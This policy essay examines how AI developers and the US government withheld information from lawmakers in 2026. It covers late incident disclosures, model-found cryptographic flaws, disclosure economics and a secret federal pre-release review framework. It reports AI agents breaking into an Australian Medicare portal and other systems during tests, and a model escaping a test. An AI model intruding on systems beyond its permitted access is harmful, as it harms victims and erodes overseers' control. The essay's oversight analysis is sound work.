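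Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The purpose could be safety, if faster research is dangerous, or protecting Anthropic's commercial lead. Either way, the case for redacting research techniques is much stronger than the case for redacting an estimate of the speed-up, from which a rival would learn very little.

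### The Medicare breach and other late disclosures

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

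The need to give defenders time, the usual case for secrecy, does not justify leaving the victim uninformed, because the victim is the defender. A private warning to the Australian government would have revealed nothing to attackers. The delay also distorted the debate elsewhere. In the weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, lawmakers in California and officials in Brussels discussed how to respond without knowing that an agent from the same company had already broken into a government portal.

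A company may disclose an incident late because it kept quiet or because it had not found the incident. The dates alone do not show which happened at OpenAI, but Anthropic's experience shows how a company can miss one. Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 test transcripts, and they found the three intrusions it disclosed on 30 July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, added a fourth case, from January. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling material to share with METR.

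Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. So the July count was wrong even though Anthropic had looked for incidents, and the error was discovered partly because Anthropic was preparing to let an outsider look too. A reporting deadline can't help until someone finds the incident, so there is good reason to also require developers to monitor their agents and search their records.

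Safeguards can also fail without lawmakers noticing. Anthropic's August 2026 report revealed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on some traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as the report's most serious disclosure. The gap opened in the same month that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, a decision the California Report then cited, and was still open when Newsom signed SB 53. It affected conversations with contractors, which is less worrying than if it had affected the general public. But a legislator who took the activation as proof that the filters covered everyone would have been mistaken for eleven months, and the public did not learn of the gap until August.

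### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

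The public had first heard of the discoveries from US agencies three days earlier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two official notices from 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect sensitive government systems, called the discoveries "a significant threat". Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, since a significant threat need not be immediate, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

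Withholding the algorithm's name contributed to the confusion. Bitcoin, for example, uses a type of mathematics called elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorized a payment. The companies did not say whether their findings affect it, so holders of the currency could only guess. But naming the algorithm might have done more harm by showing hostile intelligence services where to look.

Lawmakers already have enough information to adopt one policy. They can pay for government agencies to move to the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, without knowing which algorithm failed or how. The companies say these standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both are moving their own systems to the standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

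Lawmakers who want to regulate the models have much less evidence to work with. They do not know how much of the work the models did, how much skill the researchers contributed or what the attempts cost. A model that found the weaknesses alone for a few thousand dollars would need stricter controls than one that helped leading cryptographers over several months. The companies could perhaps answer these questions in general terms without describing an attack.

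Outsiders also cannot check that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", because the dates are secret. Dates seem less useful to an attacker than methods, although they might hint at which model made the discovery. Secrecy may also not last long, because if two companies can find such weaknesses independently within a few months, a third probably can too. The companies themselves point out that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

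### What lawmakers can infer from silence

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can withhold that information but cannot lie about it. If buyers know that the seller has the information, they can often treat silence as bad news about the product.

Suppose developers test their models and each developer gets a risk score from 1 to 5, with all five scores equally common. If nobody publishes, lawmakers assume the average, 3. Developers with a 1 or a 2 gain by publishing. The average among those still silent rises to 4, so developers with a 3 publish as well. That raises the average to 4.5, so developers with a 4 also publish. Only developers with a 5 stay silent, so lawmakers know that any silent developer scored a 5.

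Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this reasoning can fail if the audience is unsure whether a company has any information. A company with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

The earlier illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes that 1% of models are dangerous, that a test detects 80% of those and gives a false alarm for 10% of the others, and that a rule is worth passing if the probability of danger exceeds 2%. Now suppose that developers publish only negative results, and that whether they test a model does not depend on whether it is dangerous.

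If there is a 50% chance that a developer ran the test, developers test 500 out of 1,000 models and publish about 446 negative results. They withhold the 54 positive results, so lawmakers cannot distinguish those models from the 500 untested ones. About 9 of these 554 models (1.6%) are dangerous, so the rule still fails. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of testing.

| Chance that the developer tested | Silent models out of 1,000 | Dangerous models among them | Risk implied by silence | Decision |
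|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | No rule |
| 50% | 554 | 9 | 1.6% | No rule |
| 63% | 437 | 8.7 | 2.0% | Break-even |
| 90% | 196 | 8.2 | 4.2% | Rule |
| 100% | 107 | 8 | 7.5% | Rule |

At 90%, a developer's silence is suspicious enough to justify the rule, but nobody tested about half of the models whose developers stay silent, and the rule burdens those developers too. Below about 63%, silence no longer justifies the rule, so a developer with a positive result can avoid it by saying nothing.

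A duty on developers to test their models and disclose that they had tested would move lawmakers to the bottom row. Developers would publish negative results, so lawmakers could infer that an unpublished result was positive. Lawmakers would then get the full value of the test, 0.29 per model in the original example, even if no developer published a positive result. If developers had previously tested half the time, their silence would have had no value to lawmakers, so the whole 0.29 would be due to the duty.

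The duty to test is essential because a developer that only had to disclose its results could skip any test that it feared would give a positive result.

A developer may withhold even a reassuring result to protect its methods, so lawmakers cannot assume that every redacted passage hides bad news. It would help to require developers to disclose their conclusions while letting them redact the details. Lawmakers would also need to penalize false statements and ensure that someone has enough access to detect them. Even an accurate pass-or-fail result would not show whether a model barely reached the threshold or far exceeded it.

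Lawmakers can best interpret a leading developer's silence when it releases a new model, because they can expect it to have tested the model for hacking and biological risk. Silence is much harder to interpret when companies use a model only internally. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had an unreleased model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to ship. SB 53 requires no public report on such a model. Similarly, before December, a lawmaker who did not know that companies tested unreleased models on cryptography could infer nothing from the companies' silence.

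### Ways to disclose part of a finding

When a developer publishes results without methods, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, legislators learn how much a capability changed and when. That can be enough to support a rule or trigger one already in force. But they cannot tell whether the test was fair unless someone else can run a comparable one, as the UK institute did.

Delayed publication works well for software flaws because the danger falls once people install the fix. It gives legislators a record they can eventually check, but the record may arrive after they have voted. It also needs a deadline, since otherwise the company decides when the danger is over. On the day it makes a finding, the company can publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the sealed document. Legislators could later use the hash to confirm that the document existed that day and has not been changed since,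 but not that its contents are true.

A confidential briefing can give selected legislators timely details, such as which algorithm is weak or how a model broke out of a test. Those legislators may then have to ask their colleagues to vote for a law without giving the reasons. The public and most of the companies that must comply have to take those reasons on trust. The legislators also hear the developer's interpretation of events, which may be hard to challenge without their own experts present.

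Anthropic's dealings with Congress show the problem, although they did not involve a secret briefing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin says that Anthropic told Congress in writing that its models' hacks were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the models had bad goals. Anthropic later retreated from that account, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. A member of Congress with access to the transcripts, or to someone independent who had read them, could have questioned the explanation at the time.

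Outside reviewers with deep access can independently read what developers withhold from the public. The terms METR received improved over the year. METR's March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was based on an unredacted report and other materials that Anthropic supplied. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it noted. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

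Such a reviewer has seen the evidence and can give a legislator a conclusion, including whether the withheld part changes it. The legislator still cannot check reasoning that relies on secret evidence. Both of METR's autumn assessments included conclusions that Anthropic probably did not want, which is some evidence of METR's independence.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the arrangement is close to worthless because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticisms suggest that Gyges is too dismissive, but he is right about revocation. An evaluator whose access depends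 on the company's goodwill has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel, and only a law or a binding contract can remove that reason.

Companies can deceive even auditors who have deep access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out that a company had deceived them about something important. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and as of January 2026 the best existing practice reached only the lowest. The proposal would let companies and auditors publish redacted reports while giving the full versions to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. It does not mention legislators, who would still depend on a regulator or an auditor to tell them when the redacted material mattered.

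## 2026: The US government tests models under an unpublished framework

In 2026, the US government, like developers, kept information from legislators. That summer, it began reviewing frontier models before their release, under a framework that it has shown to some AI companies but refuses to publish. Legislators who want to know whether the review is too strict, too lax or unlawful have had to rely on leaks, court filings and a list of documents that the government would not release.

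### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well models can hack. The NSA director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

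Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with anyone else, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The order stated that none of this authorized mandatory licensing.

The classified process tests only for hacking. As the order is worded, the process would not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless the model was also good at hacking. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had first activated stronger safeguards because of biological risks.

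On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The timing comes from Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief in the advocacy group's lawsuit to see the framework. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, the directive required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so both models went offline worldwide. The government had never used export controls in this way.

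*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the controls to concern about technologies essential to national security and to a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that adversaries might exploit. The government first let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, naming them in an unpublished annex. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

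Whether the shutdown was proportionate depends on what happened during those 18 days. In the illustrative calculation above, a rule that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 50 if the model is dangerous is worth having only if the probability of danger exceeds 20%. Suppose those figures describe withdrawing a model for a year. An 18-day withdrawal would cost about 0.5 and prevent about 2.5 of the loss, so the threshold would still be 20%. If the company used the 18 days to fix a flaw that would otherwise have caused the whole loss, the withdrawal would prevent all 50 and the threshold would fall to 1%. To judge the shutdown, a legislator would therefore have to know, at least in general terms, what the flaw was and whether anyone fixed it.

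The legal basis was also doubtful. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this theory fits a model's outputs poorly, because they do not exist until a user asks for them, and the bureau has said that potential access is not a release. The government might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the bureau had rescinded the Biden administration rule that would have created a category for model weights.

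On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an article by the risk-analysis firm RANE, reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to "become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

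CNBC then reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government had started deciding which organizations could use the newest models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

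### What is known about the framework

The White House met its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August the White House went through the framework with selected companies.

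Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from Axios's sources, whose accounts Protect Democracy summarizes. The sources said a covered model is a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but that the framework does not clearly define either part of that description. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict its own employees from using it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

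The framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall an open model after release, so reviewing it beforehand would be more useful than reviewing a closed one. The government may have a good reason for the exclusion, such as protecting small developers or academic research, or it may have thought it could not enforce the rule. The reported restriction on employees could backfire if it kept a developer's safety staff from working on the model for a month. There may be an exception for them, but only people who have read the framework can say.

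### The freedom-of-information case

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of participating companies. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. It filed the requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records but exempts some kinds of information. None of the four bodies produced a record within three weeks, and the group sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

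The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of the substance redacted. The pages showed little except that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. The reply included an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November, and also reported that the two sides had reached an agreement in September.

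| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileges for internal advice and presidential communications |
| A draft executive order from May, which the government says covers the legal authority | 7 pages | The same privileges only |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 pages | National security, the law on cybersecurity information, and confidential business information |

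The index is more informative than the 132 redacted pages. It lists messages about trusted partners from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release, to 17 September. The government was therefore clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework, and the system was still operating in mid-September.

The national security claim looks doubtful because the exemption covers only properly classified records, and White House officials said in August that the framework was unclassified. Either the government classified it later or one of the two statements was wrong. The claim that the framework is privileged advice also looks weak. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that agencies cannot use the exemption for such advice to withhold their working law, meaning the rules they actually apply. A finished framework resembles working law more than advice, though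 that would not defeat a valid claim that the document is classified. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November.

### Does it work as a licensing system?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner had argued for the label in August, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The government sets the standard, helps choose who gets a model early and influences when everyone else does. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that together they amount to one, because the export controls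 on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

The order and the official who spoke to CNBC both contradict this. The best test of who is right would be to see what happens to a company that declines to take part, but after 12 June few companies would want to be the first to refuse. OpenAI disliked the limits on GPT-5.6 but accepted them, as one would expect under a licensing system.

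The classified test adds to the pressure because, as *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out, a developer can only find out whether its model is covered by approaching the government. But the same post also considers the possibility that the framework becomes irrelevant because nothing compels companies to join. That looked plausible in early June, but much less so after OpenAI delayed a launch.

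An ordinary licensing law would also protect the companies it regulates, because applicants can usually read the criteria, get reasons for a refusal and appeal. By its own terms, the June order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Developers may therefore have to wait for permission, as they would under a license, but without those protections. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and said officials had failed to hire the experts they would need because they had dismissed the risks.

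Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order laid the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Another article in Just Security explains that a president who wants mandatory licensing needs authority from an existing law, which the order does not cite, or a new law from Congress. Calling the system voluntary therefore matters legally, because otherwise the government would have to identify the source of its authority.

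### Which secrets the security argument covers

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published the hacking tests, developers could train models to pass or fail them, and foreign intelligence services could learn which techniques the NSA knows. If it published a list of trusted partners, attackers would know which companies to break into to reach an unreleased model. The government also says the names come from confidential customer lists. The case for secrecy is weaker for the rules than for the tests.

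| What is secret | What an adversary could gain from it | Strength of the security argument |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking tests | Knowledge of NSA techniques, or a way to game the tests | Strong |
| The score that makes a model "covered" | A target to stay just below | Moderate, but a general description would be safe |
| The trusted partners | A list of places to attack | Strong for the names, weak for the criteria used to choose them |
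| The procedure | Details of how officials and companies guard a model | Weak, apart from those details |
| The legal basis | Nothing useful | None |

The government's own index supports the last row. In it, the government claimed national security for the framework and the messages about partners, but withheld the document described as covering the legal authority only as privileged. The June order also classified only the testing process and published the outline of the procedure, including the 30 days.

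Even the tests could be less secret. Jake Taylor, the founding director of the Commerce Department's center for AI testing, argued in August for public, standardized testing tools, according to Protect Democracy. Taylor thought trusted and independent standards were worth the risk of disclosure. A fully public test would soon end up in training data, so the government probably needs to keep some tests secret. But the UK's AI Security Institute published its results for OpenAI's Astra models, which showed how much a government can safely disclose.

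### Who loses when nobody can read the rules

Keeping a rule secret limits scrutiny more than keeping the evidence secret. Suppose a public law required 30 days of government access to any model that could break into a well-defended network without help, but the evidence that a particular model could do so was classified. The developer could still argue that its model did not meet the description, a judge could examine the evidence in private, and Congress could debate whether 30 days was too long. If the rule were secret too, only the people who had read it could do any of this, and they may have little reason to object.

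California's lawmakers passed SB 813, their bill on independent verification of AI systems, without seeing the federal framework. Josh Becker, a state senator who had voted for the bill, told the court in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". He did not know whether the bill's standards would duplicate or contradict the federal ones. Federal officials had meanwhile suggested that federal policy might override state AI laws, although the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a moratorium on such laws.

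Becker also describes how publication can improve a voluntary standard. An early version of SB 813 offered companies a certification that would affect their liability. Consumer advocates read it and objected, the Legislature publicly removed the provision, and the advocates dropped their opposition. The three companies that reviewed the draft federal framework may have improved it too, but consumer groups and smaller rivals had no chance to review it.

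The secrecy also favors large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers had read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Two investors made a similar complaint in support of Protect Democracy's lawsuit. Tom Chavez, who helps found startups, said new companies have no government-relations departments and no seats "at undisclosed tables". Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that test AI systems for safety, said investors can put a price on a burdensome rule but not on an unknowable one. Both have money at stake, and Bohm's companies would gain from clear testing requirements. Their argument is still sound, because a startup can't prepare for the government's tests without knowing what they cover, which gives an advantage to incumbents that have read the draft.

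The Center for American Progress also worries about abuse. It suggests that an administration could secretly make one political party a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public would have trouble finding out if it did, because the government is withholding the partners' names and the criteria for choosing them.

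### What Congress has to work with

The government made Anthropic withdraw two models within 90 minutes. Congress could not have acted that fast, and if the danger had been as urgent as the government evidently thought, waiting for a statute would have been a mistake. The Center for American Progress, one of the framework's harshest critics, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.

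To write such a law, Congress would need to know how the present system has worked: how many models officials have reviewed, what they found, how often they asked a company to wait and whether the delay made anyone safer. The executive branch holds almost all of this information. As long as it keeps the information secret, legislators have little basis for a statute, and without a statute the executive can go on deciding case by case. In this version of the evidence dilemma, the evidence exists early enough to inform a law, but the executive can act on it without showing it to Congress.

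GOLD EAGLE, for example, depends on legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information, which were due to expire on 30 September. An official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress therefore had to consider whether to extend a law for the sake of a program whose members, terms and legal authority the government had not disclosed. Even a classified briefing would not have let businesses and experts point out mistakes in the program's design.

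A federal judge dealt with a similar problem in 2006, while Congress was holding hearings on President Bush's warrantless wiretapping program. The judge ordered the Justice Department to speed up its handling of requests for records on the program's legal justification, finding that delay would deprive the public of information vital to the debate. People could argue about whether the program was legal without knowing whom the government was wiretapping. Congress could likewise examine the authority for the AI framework without seeing the test questions.

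Stan describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the framework published. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about it. The Center for American Progress urged Congress to hold hearings and cited two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the government's powers over frontier models.

Nate Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, has introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act that covers models according to their capabilities. Mowshowitz calls this approach "tricky but in theory great" in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. It is tricky because someone has to test the models. If Congress relied on the NSA's classified test, companies would have to obey a public law whose criteria for covering a model were secret. To create a public test, Congress would need much of the evidence about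 what works that the executive branch now holds.

### The September accord and Amodei's proposal

On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

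Unlike the framework, the accord has public deadlines, so anyone can see whether a company misses one. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work before anyone has agreed what counts as adequate. The audits will help legislators only if someone outside the company and the executive branch can read the findings. The commitments are also voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen if a company dismissed an auditor whose conclusions it disliked.

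In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei repeated his June call for mandatory outside testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for mandatory risk assessments and evaluators working inside the companies. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

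David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that leading companies want rules that suit themselves. As with SB 53, the charge has some merit, because Anthropic already does much of what the plan would require. Congress could reduce that advantage by applying the rules only to the most capable models or by having the government pay for some of the tests. The plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a large concession for a company seeking protection from competition.

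The administration's framework is more vulnerable to the same charge. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of it in private, and most of their smaller rivals still cannot read the final version. If Congress took up Amodei's plan, those rivals could read the bill, testify against it and ask for exemptions before it became law. Legislators could also require that Congress receive the results of the mandatory tests, at least in summary.
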